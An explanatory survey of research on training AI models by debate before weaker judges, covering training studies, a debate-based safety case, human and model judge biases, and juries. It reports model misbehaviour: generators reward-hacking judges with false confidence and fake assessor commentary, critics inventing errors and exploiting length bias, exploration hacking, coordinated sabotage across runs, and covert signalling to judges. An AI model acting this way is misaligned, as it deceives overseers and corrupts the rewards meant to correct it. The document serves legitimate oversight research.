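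Guan and Hou (2026) describe an early attempt to train such debaters in *When Debate Fails*. Their agents did not settle into the honest behaviour that the theory predicts. Some exploited weaknesses of the estimator, and others ended up in equilibria in which the debate conveyed no information. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between incentives and optimisation, in which gradient-based training may not find an equilibrium even when the rules of the game favour it. Their results are evidence against expecting the guarantees to carry over to trained models without further work. They do not contradict the corrected theorem, which appeared a month later, because it describes what happens at an equilibrium and not whether training reaches it.

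## Training a model by debate before a weaker judge

The theory of debate concerns trained models. Irving and colleagues expected models to learn honesty by playing many games, and the equilibrium theorems describe debaters who have already found their best strategies. In 2024, DeepMind's researchers prompted their models instead of training them to debate, and used best-of-four drafting to mildly approximate training. They therefore measured how the models debate at the point where training would start.

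Training also changes the measure of success, from judge accuracy in the prompted experiments to whether the trained model answers more questions correctly. This is because, as Kenton and colleagues explain in a post about their 2026 study, they keep only the model's first answer and use everything after it to produce an accurate reward.

### Early attempts on reading questions

The first attempts used the QuALITY stories, which the judge could not see. Radhakrishnan (2023), in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, trained versions of Claude 2 to argue for assigned answers. Earlier debaters at Anthropic had failed to engage with their opponents, so each side wrote a single argument without seeing the other's. Each side's reward was the margin by which the judge preferred its answer.

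Radhakrishnan trained the judge at the same time, on questions with known answers. Over 50 training steps, the judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%. This shows that a judge can learn to read debates better, but gives little evidence about whether training the debaters helps. The debaters learned to win more often, but Radhakrishnan found no strong link between their strength and the judge's accuracy, and thought the models of the time were probably too weak to show one.

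*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) did find a link between debate training and judge accuracy. The researchers first trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate debates from earlier studies. The model then wrote two versions of each speech, continued the debate from each one to the end, and learned to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in its side. The judge was a GPT-4 Turbo model that the researchers had tuned on human verdicts, because the untuned model agreed with a consultant 72% of the time. This judge was more capable than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was that it didn't have the story being debated.

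On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with fully trained debaters than with the model trained only by imitation. Consultants trained to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. The trained debaters also quoted 96% more words from the story, while the consultants quoted 70% fewer, although the consultants' drop was barely statistically significant. When GPT-4o judged the same contests, it ranked the debaters almost exactly as the training judge had (a correlation of 0.98). It agreed much less about the consultants (0.51), apparently because some of what they learned worked only on the judge that trained them.

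To find out what made debate better than consultancy, Arnesen and colleagues varied what the judge read:

| What the judge read | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant with a randomly assigned side | 68% |
| Two consultants, one per answer, scored separately and averaged | 72% |
| The same two consultants' cases side by side | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate came from the judge hearing both sides, without either side answering the other. One-round debates did as well as two-round ones. Training had made the debaters better at finding evidence, as in the prompted experiments on hidden stories, but there was little sign that it had made them better at refuting falsehoods.

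Both studies assigned the answers, so neither could show whether debate teaches a model to answer more accurately.

### One model in two roles

In the August 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, the model produces its own answers. The researchers started with a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model and a private set of competition mathematics problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. They trained the model on half of the problems and used the other half, the validation set, only to measure progress. They had the correct answers to all the problems but did not use them in the debate rewards.

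A debate has three steps:

1. The model, as generator, works on the problem privately and writes a solution ending in a final answer.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the problem and the visible solution, and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all of this and decides whether the final answer is correct.

The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that the researchers never updated. Working alone, it solved 66.7% of the validation problems. The generator started slightly below that level and passed it after a little training. Kenton and colleagues wanted to imitate a developer who uses last year's model to supervise the training of the next one. Even the best-trained generator solved only about 77% of the problems, so the gap between it and the judge is small compared with the gap between a superhuman system and a person.

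The judge votes eight times on each solution, and the generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour. If the judge accepts the answer six times, the generator gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. The critic is therefore rewarded for rejections even when the solution is right. It loses part of its reward if its critique exceeds a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the experiment.

The generator and the critic share one set of weights, so every update affects both. For each problem, the researchers pick one turn at random, generate the turns before it once, and then sample several versions of the chosen turn. They continue the debate from each version to a verdict and update the model only on the chosen turn. About half of each batch trains the generator and half trains the critic.

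The researchers compared debate training with two other ways of training the same model. The single-player version is ordinary RLAIF, in which the judge rewards the generator's solution with no critic present. In the other, a program compares the final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training this way gives an approximate upper limit on the performance of any method that relies on the judge.

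### Accuracy over the course of training

Without a critic, the generator's accuracy on the validation problems peaked early and then fell. Its reward kept rising because it had learned to convince the judge of wrong answers.

Kenton and colleagues track this with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well the judge's verdicts match the truth. Let TP be the correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. Then

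MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 60 of those and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is about 0.52, and the generator's average reward is 0.70. If the generator then learns to make its mistakes more convincing, so that the judge accepts 68 correct and 25 wrong solutions, its reward rises to 0.93 and the MCC falls to about 0.25. The researchers count a falling MCC as reward hacking.

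In the single-player runs, the MCC fell steadily. The generator began to assert its answers with great confidence, declare problems flawed, and add commentary written as if it were the judge's or a critic's assessment. Such commentary appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

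In one of the problems, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, in order, at various times of the day, and the secretary always types the top one. At lunch a colleague learns only that letter 8 has been typed, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The generator reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either typed or still waiting, which gives 2⁷ = 128 cases, and assumed that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after some of the others have been typed. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and the correct total is 704. The judge repeated the generator's steps, including the false assumption, and accepted 128.

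With a critic, the reward rose more moderately and the MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy climbed more slowly than in the single-player runs, levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there. Training on verified answers reached the highest accuracy and also levelled off by about that point.

To check whether the two roles were still learning even though the curve was flat, the researchers matched each role against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. The critic improved for roughly the first quarter of training and the generator for roughly the first 40%. They saw no clear sign of cycling, in which each role undoes what the other has learned.

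The critic sometimes worked as intended. In one problem, the generator had to find the smallest possible value of an expression in three positive numbers. The generator required the slope of a certain cubic to reach zero, but it should have required the cubic to have three positive roots. Its answer was about 15.86, close to the true minimum of about 15.97, so it looked plausible. In fewer than 100 words, the critic pointed out that the cubic has only one real root at the value the generator had chosen, and the judge rejected the solution.

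### What the 45% figure measures

Kenton and colleagues summarise the main result as the "performance gap recovered". It is the share of the distance between single-player training and training on verified answers that debate covers:

(debate − single player) ÷ (verified answers − single player).

| Training method | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (single player) | 72.63% |
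| Debate | 74.74% |
| Verified answers | 77.30% |

The debate figure is 2.11 points above the single-player figure, and the ceiling is 4.67 points above it, so debate recovers about 45% of the gap. Khan and colleagues used a similar ratio for judges answering questions about stories they couldn't read, but here it describes the generator's answers.

In absolute terms, the gain is about one extra problem solved in every 47. The ratio is less certain than the three accuracies because it divides one small difference by another and the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were at the bottom of its reported interval, 75.85%, the same two-point gain would be 66% of the gap. The researchers calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher than the single player's, but warn that this is overconfident because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

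The figure understates debate's advantage in one respect. It compares each method at its peak, but finding the single player's peak requires an answer key. Without one, a developer would not know when to stop training and could easily train past the peak. Kenton and colleagues therefore consider it more important that debate's accuracy lasted than that it peaked higher.

The debate run also trained its generator more slowly than the single-player run did. Debate was unstable at the normal learning rate, so the researchers cut the rate to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained the generator. Slower training may also slow the generator in learning to fool the judge, which could explain some of debate's durability. The judge's steadier verdicts and the critic's successes suggest that the critic helped too, but a single-player run at the lower rate would separate the two effects.

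### What the critic learned

The word limits were essential. In preliminary runs without them, the critic's responses grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and the generator's accuracy collapsed. The judge tends to favour whoever writes more, and the critic had learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and rules, debate training probably produces a critic that exploits the judge by default.

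Even with the limits, the critic did not become an honest reviewer. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did. It pointed to steps the generator really had skipped, which the judge found convincing, and it quibbled about the wording of problems, which occasionally earned a few votes. Critics ended up behaving the same way whether the researchers had instructed them to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution.

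Kenton and colleagues partly accept this. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues as hard as possible for one side, and say that it may even lie as long as the generator's first answer improves. But they found much of its output silly, with capital letters and talk of catastrophic errors, and they worry that a critic limited to 150 words can't explain a subtle mistake properly.

The researchers had an answer key, so they could see accuracy collapse in the unlimited version. Someone training a model on questions whose answers can't be checked would have to rely on indirect signs, such as a critic that wins nearly every time, and might miss a more gradual failure.

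### Weaker judges and dishonest instructions

In a further experiment, the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem itself. The single-player generator fooled this judge faster than it had the normal one, and adding a critic slowed this but did not stop it. Letting the generator rebut the critique helped further, raising validation accuracy with the weak judge nearly to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

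This is the best evidence so far that rebuttals matter. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, the rebuttal had made no difference. Elasky and colleagues had also found that rebuttals added almost nothing in prompted debates, but left open whether they help in training. The judge's verdicts became more accurate, but the transcripts are less encouraging. Facing the weak judge, the critic often bluffed and invented errors, and the generator answered with emphasis and accusations.

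The researchers also told the generator to give a convincing wrong answer. Its accuracy started much lower, and it sometimes privately planned its mistakes. Training then raised its accuracy to about the same peak as without the instruction, because solving the problem was an easier way to earn the judge's votes. The recovery isn't specific to debate, since it happened with and without a critic, but debate again kept the judge's verdicts reliable for longer.

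When the critic was told to mislead the weak judge, training did not stop it from inventing errors. The judge's verdicts got worse, but the generator's accuracy rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call the whole experiment a mild stress test. Training can easily override an instruction in a prompt, and a model that had acquired a dishonest aim in earlier training might behave differently.

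### Why judge hacking spreads easily

When the generator was rewarded using verified answers, its reward was much higher on training problems than on validation problems. The gap was much smaller when a judge set the reward, with or without a critic. Cutting the training set to a fifth of its size widened the gap a lot for verified answers but only a little for the single-player judge.

The small gap is probably not good news here, though it usually would be. The researchers suggest that a skill needed for one mathematics problem may not help with the next, while a weakness in the judge is much the same across problems. A trick that works on a few training problems would then work on almost any other. They warn that even a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool could broadly affect a model's behaviour.

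### Can a critic learn to persuade with the truth?

The critic's reward levelled off early, so the researchers tested whether the critic could improve further. They froze the generator and trained only the critic, this time using the correct answers. When rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

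The critic could therefore often learn to tell whether a solution was right without being able to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes are too noisy to learn from or that it sticks too firmly to its first impression. Similarly, the losing debaters in the 2024 logic puzzles often named the flaw, but the judge did not act on it. A critic that cannot convince the judge limits how far debate can close the gap to verified answers, however long the training lasts.

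The critic did better than the other remedies the researchers tried. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster reward hacking. Making the generator write numbered steps of limited length lowered peak accuracy. Preliminary debates that allowed a draw did no better than the single player, and neither did debates in which the critic stayed fixed while the generator trained.

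### Another training study, and a worse-behaved critic

Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment on a smaller budget, about $250 per 100-step run. The model again proposed solutions to mathematics problems and criticised them. In the longer version of the debate, the critic spoke a second time after the proposer's rebuttal.

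| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash-class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | harder levels of the public MATH set | private competition problems |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens a turn | 50 to 150 words |
| Accuracy of solutions | rose, ending between single-player and verified training | levelled off above the single player's peak |
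| Judge's verdicts | got much worse in the longer debates | stayed reliable for longer |

With the weak judge, both versions of debate reached an accuracy between that of the single player and that of training on verified answers. But after about 50 training steps with the longer debates, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong language, and sometimes to agree at first and then attack the solution in its last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. When a copy of the debater model acted as judge, the same thing happened more slowly, and the methods no longer differed clearly in accuracy.

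The proposer could keep improving while the judge rejected its correct work because training compares the model's attempts with one another. The model makes eight attempts at each problem, and each attempt counts by how much its reward differs from the average of the eight. If the judge accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn more on average, so the proposer still learns to produce them. A harsh judge slows learning, but learning stops only if the judge can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

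Wells and colleagues are cautious about their positive result because the main runs used a single random seed and they had worked harder on the prompts for debate than on those for the single player. They think the critic's behaviour may be the more important finding and trace it to the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and give it the last word. They suggest, among other changes, a large penalty when the proposer exposes a baseless criticism, and having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

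Kenton and colleagues offer another explanation, that Wells's model had almost mastered the problems before training began, as both proposer and critic, and so had little left to learn. But the basic version of debate in DeepMind's study has the same flaws in its rules, since its critic also speaks last and earns more from every rejection. It also broke down when the critic could write at length. In both studies, an unrestrained critic exploited a weak judge, and the main difference is how well the researchers restrained it. Carro and colleagues, who mention both studies, describe preventing such exploits as an open problem.

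### Does the critic need training at all?

The theory relies on two opponents who keep improving against each other. In *Debate with self play best of n optimization* (2026), Arcadia Alignment, a research group working on scalable oversight, questions whether this is necessary. Instead of training, the group had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each of 28 problems in coding, formal proof and visual puzzles, 50 critiques of each solution, and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The group calculated which solutions would win if each side chose its best options, as rated by a weaker judge.

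On the coding problems, picking the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding an ordinary critique reversed this effect. But choosing the most damaging critiques made no measurable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks, so a critic that only follows its instructions seemed to help as much as one selected to win.

DeepMind's preliminary runs with fixed critics suggest the opposite, and the difference in methods could explain the conflict. Arcadia Alignment chose among solutions the model would already write, one problem at a time, so it could not observe a trick that the generator learns on some problems and applies to others. DeepMind's train-and-validation comparison suggests that such tricks are a large part of the danger. A fixed critic may suffice until the generator finds them. But Arcadia's method lets it test each part of the debate separately, which is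 difficult in a full training run.

### Questions with no answer key

Every training result so far comes from questions with checkable answers. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics so that they could see when the judge was wrong. The tasks that most need debate, such as open-ended research, assessing the quality of writing, and summarising very long documents, have no such check. In mathematics, a critic can point to a false step and the judge can rework it. On a question of judgement, the judge may be unable to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one, and reward hacking could be easier to learn and harder to notice.

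Even in mathematics, the study scored only final answers, so a solution that reached the right number by bad reasoning counted as a success. This also made the judge's task harder than in the theory, because a judge that found a flaw in the solution still had to consider whether the final answer was right anyway, which can mean solving the problem.

Kenton and colleagues want debate to improve accuracy, but mainly to keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. Their post gives the example of a coding agent that learns to alter the tests it is supposed to pass. They fear that if training rewards such behaviour often enough, the model may learn to cut corners in general. More accurate rewards should prevent this, but the study did not measure honesty, deception or similar behaviour.

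For questions without an answer key, they propose training with a small judge and using a stronger judge, which takes no part in the training, in place of known correct answers. The stronger judge would reveal tricks that work only on the small one, as GPT-4o did for the consultants of 2024. It would miss any weakness that both judges share, and models from the same developer are likely to share some.

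## What must hold for the winning answer to be the true one

A developer who trains a model by debate on questions without an answer key sees only which answers win. To conclude that a winning answer is true, the developer needs four premises to hold. The judge has to be right on the small questions the debate ends on. Training has to bring both debaters close to the best strategies the game allows. The model has to be able to support what it knows with arguments the judge can follow, and falsehoods must not have equally good support. The model also has to keep behaving this way on questions that nobody can check. If any premise fails, the winning answer may still be true, but winning is no longer a good reason to believe it.

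### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and two colleagues, including Irving, worked out an argument of this kind in detail. All four were then at the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. The sketch imagines a company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research. The agent works for about 12 hours at a time in a datacentre with no outside connection, replacing one or two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers then reset the datacentre. The danger the sketch covers in full is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

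| Claim in the safety case | What it needs | What the sketch leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | debaters that try every promising strategy | how to show that the model isn't holding strategies back |
| In such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a small share of cases | a judge with few systematic errors, and stable arguments | how large people's systematic errors are, and whether the arguments that matter are stable |
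| The share of errors stays small while the agent is in use | continued training by debate | uses in which developers can't rely on continued training |
| Errors at that rate can't cause unacceptable harm | a setting in which no small number of actions is disastrous | high-stakes uses |

Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, and they present the sketch as a way to find the missing evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from the practice of safety-critical industries, where engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism partly applies to the debate sketch, which covers checks during use but starts from the training method and examines only one kind of harm closely.

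### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out over training. They worry more about systematic errors, which a debater can learn to exploit, and they think getting good human judgement will be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

Model judges' errors often lean one way. In 14 of the 20 combinations of model and format that Elasky and colleagues examined, at least 70% of the judge's errors were approvals of wrong solutions rather than rejections of correct ones.

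People's errors are partly predictable too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between two language models about a detective story and name the culprit. One model accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both knew the whole story, which the judges had not read, and neither was allowed to invent facts. In most debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known bias, using first impressions, extra length, logical fallacies or professional jargon.

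Judges moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Several features of the study probably make the effect look larger than it would be in a real debate. The researchers kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six model judges. They left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not expose a fallacy, as debate relies on it to do. The longer speeches also contained an extra supporting reason, which a judge may reasonably give some weight. In training, both debaters could learn the same tricks, and the effects might partly cancel. Even so, the result shows that having an opponent does not by itself protect a judge from rhetoric. The study also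 used only four stories, so it is hard to say how far the result extends to other subjects.

Some human errors have simple remedies. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges had ended the debate immediately after changing sides in 8% of the debates they got wrong, so the researchers suggested making them wait for another round. Other errors are harder to find. Developers can check people's verdicts against known answers in mathematics, but people may make different mistakes when judging research plans, which have no known answers.

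### Planning for mistakes in unknown places

Hilton and Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed a rule for judges who are mostly reliable but make mistakes that nobody can locate. They assume that the judge is wrong on at most a share ε of the questions in some collection, which they call μ. Alice argues for a claim and Bob tries to refute it, and the rule lets Bob act out the worst case:

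1. Before the debate, Bob decides on which questions he would overrule the judge. These may make up at most a share ε of μ.
2. If the debate puts one of those questions to the judge, Bob replaces the judge's answer with any answer he likes.

If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that survives every set of mistakes of that size. Bob's list would be far too long to write down, so the developers would save a copy of him, called Cliff, and ask him about each question as it comes up. They would restore the saved copy after every question so that Cliff can't adapt his answers. They would also ask him random questions drawn from μ to check that he doesn't overrule the judge too often.

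The effect depends on the kind of claim. In the example of the company with 10,000 complaints, 6,000 describe a safety fault. If μ contains only the company's complaints and ε is 1%, Bob can overturn 100 answers, and Alice still wins with 5,900. But she could never win approval for a sound contract, because one overturned comparison is enough to reject it. The rule protects against false approvals, but it also rejects every claim that a single mistake could overturn.

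The choice of μ matters just as much. If the complaints are only 1% of a larger collection of questions, Bob can use his whole allowance on them and overturn every answer. A commenter on the post raised the general objection that the questions bearing on any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so Bob can always overrule the judge on exactly those.

Hilton and Irving had noted a related problem, that trained debaters might steer towards strange questions people rarely meet. A judge who is right on 99% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of these. Developers can find out which questions the trained debaters reach, but would still have to assume that the judge is reliable on them.

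Another commenter asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers. Someone replied that larger teams of experts could spend more time on a sample of questions, or that developers could raise ε until the model stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. They admitted that the second method sets ε by what is competitive, not by what is safe.

### Juries work only if jurors make different mistakes

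Another proposed remedy is to replace the single judge with a jury. In a 2026 theoretical paper cited by Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues show that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue that varied juries could reduce the risk.

Variety among the jurors is essential, because a jury helps when each trick fools only a minority of its members. If a rhetorical trick has an independent 60% chance of fooling each juror, it fools a majority of three jurors 64.8% of the time and a majority of fifteen about 79% of the time, so a larger jury makes the problem worse.

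Carro and colleagues tested juries of people and of models. A simple majority vote among people was right 43.1% of the time before a debate and 62.5% after it. Letting people discuss the case afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Among model judges, no way of combining verdicts significantly improved group accuracy over the whole procedure, and panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

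Discussion among the judges after the debate raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%. It slightly lowered the accuracy of panels of copies of one model, from 50.9% to 48.1%. Forcing three copies to agree lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%, because judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right.

*SLMJury* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that grade answers as correct or incorrect. The best of ten possible three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes. To assemble a better jury, a developer would need to know which questions each judge gets wrong, and that requires the missing answer key.

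### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful only if every equilibrium of its game leads the model to answer almost all questions correctly. Under a weaker standard, training could end in an equilibrium where the model answers wrongly.

Buhl and colleagues divide the premise into steps. The first is that an equilibrium pair of models exists and that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computing power than the prover. The corrected theorem supports this step only when each claim splits into few subclaims.

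Training must also have settled, which developers can check by watching whether the rewards still change. But rewards can stop changing even if the models haven't settled on the intended behaviour. In the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, accuracy levelled off even though the critic had learned to attack almost every solution.

The hardest step is to show that the models have settled on the best strategies and not merely on stable ones. Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can quickly solve games of this type when all the strategies fit in a table, which is weak evidence that training could find the best strategies. Debates between language models have far too many strategies to fit in a table, and the agents that Guan and Hou trained sometimes ended up in debates that conveyed no information.

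Buhl and colleagues think the main danger is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain strategies so that training can't reinforce them. For example, two copies of a model might both know a strong objection to an answer but never raise it, because they don't want people to learn of it. The judge would then see a debate that seemed vigorous but lacked that objection. The researchers call this view "mostly a hunch", and they know of no reliable way to rule out exploration hacking.

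To test for exploration hacking, the researchers suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, that is some evidence that she was already playing as well as she could. The test is weaker if Bob is a copy of Alice, since he might hold back the same objections during the extra training. Other ideas include looking inside the model, or building models that hack exploration on purpose and testing countermeasures on them. The researchers still find exploration hacking easier to define than scheming, because they only have to show that the model isn't giving up a large reward.

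### What an argument can and cannot support

At best, a debate reaches the verdict that would follow if the debaters expanded every argument and counterargument and a judge settled each one. Buhl and colleagues name two ways that verdict could be wrong even if the judge decides every point correctly.

Some true answers have no step-by-step justification. An experienced researcher may sense that a project will fail without being able to prove it, and a model may learn the same kind of judgement from many examples. In a debate, such an answer can lose to a worse one that is easier to defend. Provers also need stable arguments, because the prover-estimator theorem guarantees very little for unstable ones.

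Buhl and colleagues find the second possibility more worrying, that some false answers may have arguments that look sound. A debater can change the meaning of a term from one part of the argument to another. Suppose it claims that a drug prolongs life and splits this into two subclaims, that the drug is effective and that any effective drug prolongs life. The first uses "effective" to mean that the drug lowers a blood marker, and the second uses it in a stronger sense. A judge who sees only one branch may accept either subclaim. Cross-examination would catch the switch, but prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination.

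Researchers also disagree about which subjects suit debate. Buhl and colleagues limit their agent to AI research without value judgements, partly because they expect people to be less biased there. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) is more pessimistic about alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. It argues that much of this work has no clear criteria for success and that people make systematic errors in judging it, so even agents that aren't trying to deceive could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments. The forum version adds that debate may not help, because it has no good way to combine pieces of evidence that share a source of error.

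Both views could be right about different tasks. An experiment can settle whether a method of storing data speeds up a program. But whether a set of tests shows that a model is safe depends on how much the tests overlap, and a judge who checks one test at a time can't see the overlap.

### Questions that nobody can check

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, compares debate with weak-to-strong generalisation, the hope that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's flawed labels will still learn the intended behaviour. In April 2025, DeepMind was more hopeful about improving the supervisor's feedback through debate than about understanding and controlling generalisation well enough to rely on it, because of debate's theoretical properties. Since then, the 2026 correction has weakened one of the main theorems about debate, while the training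 study has added some experimental support.

Even with better feedback, a model must generalise, because users will ask questions that training didn't cover. DeepMind wants to try this kind of oversight on tasks where AI systems could surpass people, such as a debate about the best design for a carbon-capture technology, with expert scientists as judges. The scientists could check some of the claims, but they might have to build the plant to find out whether the winning design was the best.

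Buhl and colleagues reduce the problem by continuing to train the agent while it works. Developers keep running debates about its actions and regularly update it on the results. A separate "checker" version then debates the finished paper several times, and the developers use the paper only if it passes every time. But repeating the debate doesn't help if the judge in every round has the same blind spot.

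The safety case also assumes that a small error rate keeps the harm small. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions per run, an average of 10 (0.1%) are bad, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If the bad actions are independent, the chance of 50 in one run is far below one in a billion. But an agent that behaves well in most runs and badly in a few could reach 50 in up to a fifth of its runs with the same average. The resets and continued training are meant to prevent this kind of coordination. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of one system might coordinate without exchanging messages, and that an agent might interfere with the reset.

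None of this works where a single error could be disastrous. In those settings, a developer would need evidence that the model won't behave differently once training pressure is gone, and the sketch has only early ideas for how to get it.

### Winning with true evidence and a hidden aim

Even if all four premises hold, a debate could still give the judge a view on a question that nobody debated. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. The bridge is unsafe, and the debater who says so wins. Many pieces of true evidence would have supported the claim, but the debater picks those that suggest neglected maintenance as the cause. The judge rules correctly but also comes away with a view on why the bridge is unsafe.

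Holland and colleagues, who work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, analysed this freedom in the stochastic debate protocol of 2023, in which Alice states a probability for each step and Bob may object. Alice can raise or lower every figure slightly to signal one of two hidden hypotheses. If she changes each figure by less than

1 ÷ (16*d*), where *d* is 150*K* rounded up,

an honest Bob almost never has grounds to stop her. Her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the computation itself would give. The information she passes on about the hidden hypothesis grows at least in proportion to Δ²*T*, up to a ceiling, where Δ is the size of the change and *T* is the number of steps.

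For *K* = 1, the largest such change is 1/2,400, or about 0.04 percentage points. A coin that landed heads too often by that much would seem fair after a few thousand tosses. After 5.76 million, the surplus of heads would be about twice what chance typically produces, and an observer could begin to detect the bias. The problem therefore arises only in very long computations, which are also the ones that debate is meant to make checkable.

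The theorem measures how much a transcript reveals about the hidden hypothesis. It doesn't measure whether the judge notices or comes to believe something false, and the researchers mention distorted beliefs only as an alternative one could study. The experiment by Liu and colleagues comes closer to measuring how judges respond, since it shows that presentation affects people's verdicts, but its judges were answering the question under debate.

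Holland and colleagues propose also letting Bob object when Alice's figures are biased in the same direction over many steps. An honest Alice still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice who shifts her figures by 1/(*d*√*W*) or more wins less than 1% of the time. Here *W* is the number of recent steps Bob may point to. With *K* = 1, catching a shift of 1/2,400 requires a window of 256 steps, which the judge must do more work to check. Catching a shift a tenth as large requires a window a hundred times as long.

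Buhl and colleagues had already noted that debates about whether a paper contains false claims might miss true but misleading ones. They hoped to catch some of these by debating the agent's individual actions as well.

### True answers that the model does not believe

The safety case defines honesty as "outputting correct answers", which is closer to what Evans and colleagues call truthfulness. The difference matters when a model chooses the answer it expects to win with. Suppose that the model and the judge start out disagreeing on 100 questions. The model is right on 70 and the judge on 30. Debate persuades the judge of the truth on 60 of the 70 and doesn't mislead it on the other 30. A model that predicts these verdicts perfectly and always argues for the winner behaves as follows:

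| Questions | Answer the model gives | True? | Does the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | its own | yes | yes |
| 30 | the judge's | yes | no |
| 10 | the judge's | no | no |

The model gives 90 correct answers, 20 more than if it had reported its beliefs, so debate works very well when measured by accuracy. But 40 of its answers are insincere, and checking them against an answer key would catch only the 10 that are wrong.

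An opponent could point out that the model doesn't believe what it is arguing. In the 30 cases where the answer is true anyway, the opponent would be correct about this but should still lose, because the judge has to decide which answer is true. Debate rules therefore can't penalise this kind of insincerity without also penalising true answers.

Someone who only wants to know whether a bridge is safe can accept a true answer from an insincere model. But when debate fails to lead the judge to the truth, a model that has learned to predict verdicts gives the wrong answer the judge would favor. The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues rests on this weakness.

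Asking a neutral question, as *The MASK Benchmark* does, would expose a model that changes its answer only when a judge is present, but not one that predicts the judge's opinion in every setting. Buhl and colleagues leave open how far honest answers, even if developers could get them, would lead to good behavior when the model acts on its own.
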